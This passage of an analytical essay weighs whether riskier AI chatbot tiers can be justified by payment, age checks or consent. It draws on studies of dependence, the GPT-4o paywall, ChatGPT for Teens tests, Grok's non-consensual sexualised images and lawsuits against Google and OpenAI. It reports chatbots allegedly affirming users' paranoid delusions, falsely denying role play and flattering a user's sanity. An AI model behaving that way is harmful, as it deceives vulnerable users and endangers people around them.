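One advantage of concentration is that it makes vulnerable people easier to find. A detector that correctly classifies 90% of vulnerable users and 90% of everyone else would flag 18,000 vulnerable people and 98,000 others among the original million users, so only 16% of its alarms would be right. Among the 59,000 subscribers, it would flag 9,000 vulnerable people and 4,900 others, so 65% would be right. A company that knows its paid tier attracts dependent users can therefore monitor and support them there with far fewer false alarms, and has less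 excuse for not doing so.

### What studies of heavy ChatGPT users found

The most useful data on dependence come from two linked studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues such as pet names or requests for support. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with power users, who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

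Power users' conversations contained more emotional cues than other users' did, but most power users rarely or never triggered a given classifier for these cues. The cues came mainly from the top tenth, and a few people triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were only slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend. Heavy use and emotional reliance therefore overlap only partly, as do high spending and problem gambling.

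The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial in which 981 people completed four weeks of using GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and they socialised less with other people. These links held after the researchers accounted for people's starting scores.

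The trial doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness, because participants decided how long to talk. Someone whose month was going badly might have used the chatbot more for that reason. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight average drop in loneliness over the four weeks could reflect the chatbot, the season or something else. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, about half of Ruth's use on most evenings.

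In the trial, people who socialised less at the start later used the chatbot more, but the correlation was only −0.09, so it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in use. If isolation is just as weakly related to willingness to pay, a paywall would hardly concentrate isolated people. But participants received $100 for taking part, and most aimed for the minimum five minutes. People who choose a chatbot for company and pay for it themselves could behave quite differently.

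Neither study compares paying users with free ones. Phang and colleagues grouped people by how much they used voice mode, and everyone in the trial got a free account with limits at least as generous as a typical Plus subscription's. Heavy users are presumably more likely to subscribe, but that is an inference from how the plans work.

Later research hasn't filled the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on AI companions mixed, with some studies linking heavy use to loneliness and dependence and others finding less loneliness or no measurable effect. De Freitas cites a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games each day. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyzed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions and found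 that 9.5% described emotional dependency or addiction, while 71% mentioned no harm. These results make it harder to assume that most people who pay for a companion are dependent on it, but they don't compare people who pay with people who don't.

OpenAI could settle much of this with its own records. The best data would come from the weeks before 7 August 2025, when both free and paying users had GPT-4o. OpenAI could check whether heavy users of the model in July who later subscribed to get it back had already shown more signs of attachment or crisis than those who didn't. Because this would measure vulnerability before the paywall existed, it would isolate the paywall's selection effect. Comparing subscribers with free users in December would be much less informative, because four months with different models could have changed both groups.

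### What the 0.1% figure can show

OpenAI announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which is good evidence that retiring it would directly affect a small share of users. But the figure doesn't measure the model's popularity among subscribers. If it covers all ChatGPT users and, for illustration, 5% of them were paying, then about 2% of paying users chose GPT-4o on a given day. More would have used it at least once a week.

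The figure also doesn't show who those users were. The published numbers are consistent with all or none of them being among the 0.15% who show heightened attachment in a given week. Those two possibilities would mean very different things for the tier's safety.

A small group can also account for a large share of the harm. If GPT-4o's remaining users, about 0.1% of all users, were 50 times as likely as other users to have a mental health crisis, they would have about 5% of the crises. There is no evidence that the true ratio is near 50, but the percentage of users alone can't rule it out.

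The word "still" in OpenAI's announcement also matters, because people who stay with an old model for months are a selected group. Suppose that each month 30% of the ordinary users in the tier of 59,000 people move to the default model, but only 5% of the vulnerable users do. After six months, about 5,800 ordinary users and 7,400 vulnerable ones remain. The vulnerable share has risen from 17% to 56% with no change in price, even though the number of vulnerable users has fallen. Low usage late in a model's life is therefore a poor reason to relax its safeguards.

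### The upgrade in Gavalas v. Google

A lawsuit against Google describes one way a person in distress might come to pay for more access to a chatbot. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, killed himself in October 2025. His father sued Google the following March, alleging that its chatbot, Gemini, drew his son into delusions and guided him on a violent mission near Miami's airport shortly before his death (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*).

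Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, travel planning and writing help. He was going through a difficult divorce but had no documented mental health history, according to IBTimes UK. He asked Gemini about upgrading to Google AI Ultra, which costs about $250 a month, for "true AI companionship", and the chatbot allegedly encouraged him. On 15 August he activated Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most advanced model. The complaint alleges that Gemini then took on a persona he hadn't requested and that his condition worsened quickly.

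Chow (2026), in *'Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real'*, adds that Gavalas once asked Gemini whether they were role-playing, and that it allegedly told him they were not. The complaint also alleges that his messages triggered 38 internal "sensitive query" flags, none of which led Google to restrict his account or intervene. Google replied that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play, and that Gemini had told him it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It said its models generally do well in such conversations but aren't perfect. In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) summarises Google's argument that the claims are about what the chatbot said, not how it was designed, and so raise difficult questions about free speech.

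If the allegations are true, Gavalas wanted companionship before he paid, and a price more than twelve times that of ChatGPT Plus didn't deter him. That fits the idea that need makes people more willing to pay. Screening his medical history would have found nothing, which shows a limit of that method. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's newest model, not an older one kept for subscribers, so the case is more about paying for companionship than about paying for a legacy model. The upgrade is also hard to separate from everything else happening to him, including the divorce and a pending criminal case.

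A single lawsuit can't show how often this happens, but a company can still stop its chatbot from recommending an expensive plan to someone who says they want it for companionship.

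## Can age checks keep a riskier tier to adults?

Age checks could keep most minors out of a riskier tier, but only if everyone has to prove their age to enter. OpenAI mostly estimates age from how people use ChatGPT, and at one point its software reportedly misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Even a perfect age check would not protect vulnerable adults.

### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

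On 14 October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" in December. 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* quotes the post, in which he said that OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less enjoyable for the many users without mental health problems. Fortune (2025) reported that, after critics objected, he compared the plan to R-rated films and said ChatGPT would still respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis. The plan therefore required OpenAI to recognise both minors and people in crisis.

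Altman hadn't warned his staff about the announcement, which came hours after OpenAI introduced a council of eight outside experts on wellbeing and AI. When the company briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They expected erotica to make some users emotionally dependent and thought minors would inevitably gain access. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead.

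Better age checks would address the council's worry about minors but not its worry about dependence. Limiting the mode to text, as OpenAI planned, wouldn't address dependence either, because people can grow attached to a chatbot through text alone. The council's warning was a good reason to find out how many people the mode would hurt before launching it. But the warning isn't evidence of that number, because the council was judging a product that nobody had yet tested on the public.

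OpenAI moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, put it off again in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, gives several reasons. Engineers struggled to get explicit text from models trained to avoid it, and models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios. Some investors saw a "relatively small upside" and a risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date, though OpenAI had not cancelled it, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

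### How OpenAI estimates age

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says the company will put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom where they conflict. OpenAI began using age prediction across ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. If the prediction is uncertain, the account gets the under-18 protections.

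If the software mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI stops predicting a person's age once they pass the check. Until then the prediction can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may get the teen version instead.

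If the aim is to keep minors out of a riskier tier, this system asks the wrong people for proof of age. A 40-year-old whom the software takes for a minor has to prove their age to get full access, but a 15-year-old whom it takes for an adult gets it without proof.

OpenAI can make the software stricter, but then it will misclassify more adults. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, about 100 million of them under 18, so this table assumes the other 900 million are adults. Only the 12% error rate comes from reporting, and the other rates are invented.

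| Setting | Minors taken for adults | Adults taken for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 25% (25 million) | 1% (9 million) |
| Middle | 12% (12 million) | 5% (45 million) |
| Strict | 3% (3 million) | 20% (180 million) |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one catches 9 million more minors but misclassifies 135 million more adults, or 15 adults for each extra minor. That is a lot of trouble for people who may only want help with a spreadsheet. A company can avoid most of it by asking for proof of age only from users who request the riskier tier.

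### Would 12 million minors have used adult mode?

If the software misclassifies 12% of 100 million minors as adults, that is 12 million minors a week. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the Journal reported the 12% as a figure from one point in time, and OpenAI replied that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. The Next Web reports that about 10% of all users, rather than of minors alone, could be misclassified.

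Twelve million is an upper bound on how many of these minors would use the mode in a week, because it counts everyone the software would let through, including many who would never hear of the mode or have no interest in it. If one in ten tried it, 1.2 million would get in. If OpenAI also required proof of age and this stopped 95% of them, 60,000 would.

The bound holds only for that week and that error rate. Different minors use ChatGPT in different weeks, so the total over a year could be higher. Some would also use a parent's account, and teenagers who badly want access will try harder to look like adults than the average teenager.

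It also isn't clear which minors the 12% covers. Anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 gets the teen version automatically, so the software matters mostly for minors who lie about their age. Suppose 20 million of the 100 million minors claim to be adults. If the 12% is an average over all minors, the 12 million whom the software misses must all be among those 20 million, so 60% of those who lie get through. If the 12% covers only those who lie, the software misses 2.4 million.

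An outside test suggests that minors can get past age checks by lying about their age. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then wrote as young teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some prompts said that the user was 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but OpenAI's system never moved any of the accounts to the teen version. The accounts were new, and the software may need more than a week to recognise a pattern, but children who state their age should be the easiest to detect.

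Proof of age at entry would therefore protect a riskier tier much better than prediction. Altman had promised to admit only "verified adults", and The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* says ChatGPT's app code included planned age verification, but The Next Web says OpenAI was relying on prediction rather than hard identity checks. A selfie alone can't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, whereas an identity document gives a date of birth and a photo that Persona can compare with the user's face. A strict check would also exclude adults who have no such document or won't show it to a company in order to read erotica.

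### What the teen version changes

ChatGPT for Teens, the stricter version that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, uses the same underlying model as the adult version, with different settings, instructions and filters. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that the model isn't supposed to engage in romance, claim to have feelings, call itself a friend or encourage emotional dependence. Teenagers and parents can set Quiet Hours, when the chatbot is unavailable, and a linked parent can receive alerts about a possible crisis. The app also suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*, 2026).

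Common Sense Media ran the same prompts on teenagers' accounts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit romantic and sexual role play both times, but its behaviour as a companion hardly changed. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. A teenager could also get around Quiet Hours by changing their device's time zone.

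The results on mental health were mixed. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service.

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Suggested telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

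The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 64% to 32% for psychosis and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen settings may not have caused these shifts. The reviewers thought much of the content of the crisis replies was clinically sound, and the model generally didn't supply methods of self-harm.

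The alerts to parents worked worse than the replies. Testers set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney, who runs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, said the new version wasn't acting very differently from the old one. That is fair on friendship and crises, but the teen version would differ sharply from an adult mode on sexual content. An age check could therefore do a lot to keep minors away from erotica. It would do much less to protect them from dependence, because the teen version still behaves like a companion.

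### Could a company screen for vulnerability too?

Ruth, the lonely 58-year-old bookkeeper, would easily pass any age check, and so would a 36-year-old in the middle of a psychotic episode. Altman's announcement distinguished users with mental health problems from users without them, which raises the question of whether a company could check for those problems too.

Age is much easier to check than how well someone will cope with a flattering chatbot, which no document records. Birth dates are printed on identity documents, and a company can improve its software's age estimates by comparing them with real birth dates. A questionnaire about psychological risk would miss people who don't know they are at risk, and anyone eager to get in could give the answers the company wants. Medical records would miss people with no psychiatric history, like Jonathan Gavalas, and anyone who fell ill after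 passing the check.

That leaves the conversations themselves. In the tests of the teen version, ChatGPT offered no crisis resource in about a quarter of the replies that needed one, yet it offered one in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD that didn't need one. In another test, someone described three sleepless days, voices and secret messages, then claimed to have been joking. ChatGPT deleted the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended speaking to an adult. These tests measured what the chatbot wrote, and a separate detector might detect more. In an earlier assessment, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI missed warning signs of conditions including depression, mania and psychosis.

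Screening for vulnerability would also intrude much more on users' privacy. A company can check someone's age once and delete the document, but it would have to keep reading their conversations to judge their mental health. A safety router already does some of this, but it only needs to react to the current conversation. Screening people for access would mean keeping a record that Ruth, for example, is probably depressed, which could harm her if it leaked or if the company used it for advertising. Users who knew about the record might also hide their worst moments from the chatbot, as some GPT-4o users said they did because of the router.

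Refusing everyone with a psychiatric diagnosis would be simpler, but it would be unfair to most of them. In an invented example, 10,000 people apply for a riskier tier, and 2,000 of them have a diagnosis. The model would seriously harm 2% of those 2,000 and 0.5% of everyone else, which is 40 people in each group. Excluding everyone with a diagnosis would prevent half of the serious harm but turn away 1,960 people who would have been fine. This example assumes that a diagnosis quadruples the risk. If it raised the risk by less, the exclusion would be even harder to justify.

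A diagnosis also depends partly on access to a psychiatrist. The rule would exclude someone who has managed bipolar disorder well for twenty years but admit someone with an undiagnosed illness. It could also discourage people from seeking a diagnosis. American disability law generally requires a business's safety rules to be based on actual risks rather than stereotypes, although courts disagree about how far it applies to online services.

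A company could instead invite applicants to mention a history of mania or psychosis and still give them access, but monitor them more closely and switch them to the default model earlier. People would then have less reason to lie about their history, and they could add an advance instruction like the one Ruth might write while well.

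## What if the harm falls on people who did not consent?

A user's consent can justify a risk only to that user. Ruth, the lonely bookkeeper, may risk her own peace of mind, but she can't consent for her sister or a stranger. If a model mainly endangers other people, its users' willingness to pay and accept the risk is no reason to give them access. A flattering model is harder to classify, because it mostly endangers its user but may sometimes contribute to violence against someone else.

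### What consent cannot cover

Mill's case for personal freedom doesn't cover harm to others, and under Feinberg's maxim, consent excuses a harm only to the person who gave it. Better-informed consent doesn't change this, because an adult who has read every warning and passed a comprehension test has still consented only for themselves.

Not every risk to others requires their consent, though. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never consented, and societies accept this because nearly everyone benefits from roads, the danger of each journey is small, and drivers need licences and insurance. Drivers' willingness to risk crashing doesn't justify the danger to pedestrians. A riskier model that endangers outsiders needs a similar defence, based on how likely and serious the harm is, what the people at risk gain, and what prevents misuse. That defence isn't available when harm is the purpose of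 the use, because a person's enjoyment of harming someone doesn't count as a benefit to weigh against the harm.

### Grok's paywall

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter pictures. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress real women and children in photographs or pose them sexually. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

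Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 to estimate that there were about three million sexualised images of men, women and children. That sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which the group scaled up to more than 23,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives 23,000 as a minimum, but sampling error alone could move this estimate by about 20% either way.

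Neither estimate measures how many of the people shown had consented, and the Center counted swimwear as sexual. But if only a tenth of the 1.8 million images showed real women who hadn't consented, that would be 180,000 in nine days.

X could have blocked many of these requests with a simple filter. *Grok'd*, by the research group Centre for Information Resilience, analysed 1,625 requests from a single hour on 7 January. Of these, 72% targeted women, and 98% of those were sexualised. More than half of all the requests repeated similar wording whose only purpose was to undress or degrade someone.

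Late on 8 January, X introduced a paywall instead. Grok started answering image requests with a message that only paying subscribers could use the feature, along with a link to subscribe. A subscription cost $8 a month, according to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*, and subscribers could still post such images publicly on X.

People who didn't want to pay could still make pictures in the separate Grok app without a subscription, Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported. CIR found that Grok's website required no login, bank card or proof of age, and a CIR staff member used it to edit a childhood photo of themselves to show them in a bikini. Jess Davies, a British campaigner whom an X user had already digitally undressed, uploaded her own picture to the app the morning after the change. The app put her in a bikini and added fake nipples she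 hadn't asked for, according to Daily Herald's *Grok limits image generator after backlash over sexualized AI pictures*.

Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, called the paywall "insulting" to victims. Its spokesperson said X had turned a feature that allowed unlawful images into "a premium service" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). Emma Pickering of Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, called the change "the monetisation of abuse". Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham, wondered whether X was using the crisis to sell subscriptions. Nobody has shown that this was X's motive, but Pickering's criticism doesn't depend on motive, because after the change, someone who wanted to use Grok's account to humiliate a woman in front of her followers had to be a paying customer of X.

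### What X and the regulators did next

On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X also stopped users from generating such images through Grok on its platform in places where they are illegal. The account's image tools remained available only to paying subscribers.

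The nonprofit AI Forensics found that around half of a sample of Grok's images on X at the turn of the year showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%, according to its report *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). A paywall reduces the number of images, but it changes the share that are abusive only if abusers are less willing to pay than other users. So either the abusers were unusually reluctant to pay, or X was already filtering requests by then. The published figures don't show which.

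Grok's app and website remained much more explicit, and AI Forensics reported that people could use them to make images with full nudity or sexual acts. After X announced new curbs, nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and Grok sometimes sexualised people even when they warned that the subjects did not consent. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit content still on the platform.

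Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days of the paywall. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January and continued it after X's changes (Ofcom, 2026). By October it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). CIR notes that Britain's Online Safety Act appears to cover Grok's images when X's users can see them, but not when someone makes the same images on Grok's own website.

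The European Commission announced its investigation on 26 January in a press release, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and had not finished it by early December. EU law requires X to assess the risks its service creates, but Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026.

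### Does payment make abusers easier to catch?

X argued that the paywall helps ensure that people who abuse Grok's account "can be held accountable", according to Gizmodo. CIR is very critical of Grok but makes a better case for the paywall. A paying user leaves billing details, so a platform can identify them more easily, and someone who has lost an account can't open another as quickly. X accepts cryptocurrency, which weakens this argument, but even paying that way is too much trouble for many casual abusers.

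Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. PBS reports that EU regulators found X doesn't meaningfully verify who is behind the badges it sells for $8 a month. The European Commission fined X €120 million, partly over those badges. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X has asked an EU court to annul the fine, with support from the US Justice Department.

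Traceability also deters people only if someone acts on it. In a hypothetical case where payment raises the chance of identifying an abuser from 30% to 90%, but the authorities punish only one identified abuser in a hundred, the chance of punishment triples, but only from 0.3% to 0.9%. Pickering accepts that the paywall may improve traceability slightly, but points out that conviction rates for intimate image abuse are very low.

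X already had leads before it required anyone to pay. CIR found at least a rough location for 16 of the 20 most prolific accounts, and most of the 20 were not new. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose pictures users had sexualised, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. Billing records would help X most with bans, which it can impose without waiting for the police.

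The claim about volume is stronger. Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, and each image prevented spares someone harm. But before the paywall, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour from Grok's account, compared with an average of 79 from five other leading deepfake sites. Even a 90% reduction would have left about 670 an hour.

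The more serious problem is that X could have blocked the images for everyone. Taking GPT-4o away from Ruth deprives her of something she values and may be entitled to want, whereas a subscriber who can no longer undress a stranger in a photograph loses nothing worth protecting. X extended the block to subscribers six days later, which suggests that it didn't need to sell them this ability.

A subscription can still be a useful extra safeguard for image tools that have legitimate uses. Karen Middleton of the University of Portsmouth suggested checking identity and consent before transforming an image, which suits this harm better because the consent that matters is that of the person in the picture.

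### When a flattering model endangers someone else

Grok's images hurt outsiders directly, but a sycophantic model can also endanger them indirectly by agreeing with what its user believes about them. If Ruth complains that her sister is jealous of her, the model may agree, and the sisters may drift apart. Human friends do this too, and no company could prevent all of it. Agreeing is much more dangerous, though, when a deluded user thinks someone close to them is an enemy.

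In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT validated his paranoid delusions over months of conversations and helped direct them at her (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). Soelberg had posted hours of video of his chats online. ChatGPT affirmed his beliefs that a printer in the house was a surveillance device and that his mother and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. It also assured him that he wasn't mentally ill.

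The estate blames GPT-4o's design and calls Adams "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT". The public chats contain no specific discussion of killing her or himself, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but did not address whether the allegations were true. It also said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress and had begun routing sensitive conversations to safer models. The deaths happened before OpenAI put GPT-4o behind a paywall, so they are evidence about the model rather than the paid tier.

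*Doe v. OpenAI* is a stalking case that an anonymous woman filed in California in April 2026. She alleges that GPT-4o reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous. He sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). In her account, the model caused harm by confirming his beliefs and by giving him professional-looking documents faster than he could have written them himself.

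Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026) reports that the man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, believed he had found a trillion-dollar cure for sleep apnea. When he questioned his own mental state, GPT-4o allegedly rated him "level 10 in sanity". In January 2026, police arrested him on four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. He was later found incompetent to stand trial.

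Doe also alleges that OpenAI had warnings. In August 2025 its automated systems flagged him for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and deactivated his account. A member of the safety team restored it the next day, although it contained a chat titled "Violence list expansion" and others naming people he was targeting. Doe says she later reported him herself, and that OpenAI called her report extremely serious but took no action against him. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing her complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts, and pointed to the same improvements in handling distress.

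Robert Tauler, a lawyer outside the case, told the Daily Journal that the link between the model and Doe's injuries was very weak. Another outside lawyer, Nathan Mubasher, thought OpenAI would find the decision to restore the account much harder to defend than anything the model wrote. If the allegations are right, a better human decision after the alarm would have been the stronger safeguard, whichever model the user had.

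Both men might have become dangerous without a chatbot, and neither case shows how often this happens. The same is true of *Gavalas v. Google*, which alleges a plan for violence near Miami's airport. Most people with psychosis never attack anyone. If 100,000 people used an old model and OpenAI's general estimate applied to them, about 70 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and perhaps none would be a danger to others.

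A rare danger to outsiders doesn't rule out a riskier tier, but users should be able to waive only the protections that serve them alone. Many campaigners for GPT-4o would accept a waiver in place of the safety router. Such a waiver could reasonably cover reminders to Ruth that she is relying on the model too much, since those protect only her, but not a protection for Soelberg that also served his mother.

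Protecting the user and protecting others are difficult to separate in practice. A provider might switch off everything except a detector for threats against others, but it would have found no explicit threat in Soelberg's public chats, where the visible warning was his delusion. To protect people like Adams, a provider has to respond to signs of psychosis even when the user has asked it not to. Most of those users will never hurt anyone, so openly switching them to the default model is usually enough.

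### Access to models that can hack

AI companies restrict who can use models with strong hacking ability. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at hacking. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. OpenAI runs a trusted-access scheme for cybersecurity, and only approved defenders can use its Daybreak tiers.

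Suppose a hospital's computers have a flaw that nobody knows about. A model that can find it would help the hospital's security team, but it would equally help a gang that wants to lock the hospital's records and demand a ransom. Both would accept any risk to themselves, and the gang already risks prison. Requiring consent therefore wouldn't screen out attackers, and neither would charging for access, since the gang could treat the fee as a business expense.

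Vetting covers identity, purpose and accountability, which help distinguish users who are likely to harm others from those who are not. Knowing an applicant's identity lets a company check their record and exclude them if they have misused a model before. Purpose matters because the same request can serve to repair a computer or to break into one, depending on whose computer it is. Accountability means that someone can review what the user did, withdraw access and, if necessary, go to the police. X's paywall identified users only weakly and did hardly anything to establish their purpose or hold them accountable.

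Tiered access can be justified by its benefits to other people as well as by the user's freedom. When a hospital's security team uses a model to fix a flaw, the patients whose records were exposed benefit. Consent still has a role, but it comes from the system's owner, who would bear the damage if a test went wrong. The patients can't each give permission, which is one reason for the model's provider to monitor what approved users do.

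Vetting has its own problems. An approved employee can turn criminal, thieves can steal a login, and a small hospital may struggle to get approved when a large bank does not. A provider can reduce these problems with monitoring and a fairer application process, but asking users to accept more risk would not solve any of them.

### Sorting cases by who bears the harm

The table sorts the cases by who would be hurt and what could justify giving someone access.

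| Use | Who mainly bears the harm | What could justify access | Room for a tier based on the user's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth talks to a flattering model | Ruth | Her informed consent, with help if she gets worse | Yes |
| An adult writes erotica about invented adults | The user | Proof of age and informed consent | Yes |
| A deluded user discusses people he knows | The user and those people | Nothing, while he is too ill to consent | None until he recovers |
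| A security tester looks for flaws | The system's owner and its users | Vetting and the owner's permission | None |
| Someone undresses a photo of a real adult | The person pictured | That person's permission | None |
| Someone makes sexual images of a child | The child | Nothing | None |

The first and third rows can describe the same model, and even the same subscriber a few months apart. A company can still offer the flattering model to adults who understand it if it keeps the protections for other people on for every user.

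Whether a tier is acceptable depends on how much danger it still poses to people who did not consent. If 100,000 people used the tier and it led to one extra serious assault in fifty years, most people would probably tolerate it, as they tolerate much larger risks from alcohol. If it led to one every month, the company should close the tier, however carefully its subscribers had consented. Nobody has measured the actual rate. A provider that wants to sell such a model should at least investigate every case where a user seriously hurts someone.

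## Can a waiver or a subscription shift legal responsibility?

A clear waiver could weaken some legal claims against a company that sells a riskier chatbot, mainly claims of ordinary negligence. It probably wouldn't defeat a claim that the chatbot was a defective product, and it can't excuse gross negligence, fraud or a breach of safety law. A subscription alone shifts very little responsibility, because paying for a product doesn't show that the buyer knew it was dangerous. Courts have hardly begun to apply these rules to chatbots. The most relevant lawsuits are in California, including one over a man who died after he resumed using the restored GPT-4o.

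### Two ways to accept a risk

Under the American doctrine of assumption of risk, people who accept a danger can lose some or all of their right to sue over it. They accept it expressly when they sign a release, as customers of gyms and skydiving schools do. California courts usually enforce a clearly worded release against a claim of ordinary negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care.

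People can also accept a risk by what they do. In the leading California case, *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), Kendra Knight lost a finger after another player knocked her down and stepped on her hand in a casual game of touch football. The court ruled against her because players have no duty to protect each other from risks that are part of the game. But if the defendant had a duty and broke it, a victim who knew about the danger can still sue. The jury then reduces the damages by the victim's share of the fault.

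A chatbot company might argue that some attachment is part of using a warm companion, as collisions are part of football. That argument wouldn't cover a failure to notice that a user is suicidal, which nobody wants from a companion. A court would therefore be more likely to reduce the award to someone who kept using a chatbot despite knowing its dangers than to deny it.

### The patient who signed a release

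Hugo Tunkl signed a form when he entered a University of California hospital, agreeing not to hold the hospital responsible for its staff's negligence. He later sued over his treatment. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce the form because it affected the public interest. The court listed six characteristics of contracts that affect the public interest and said a contract needn't have all of them to qualify.

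| Sign | Tunkl's hospital | A paid tier for an older chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The business is suitable for public regulation | Yes | Yes, and several states already regulate chatbots |
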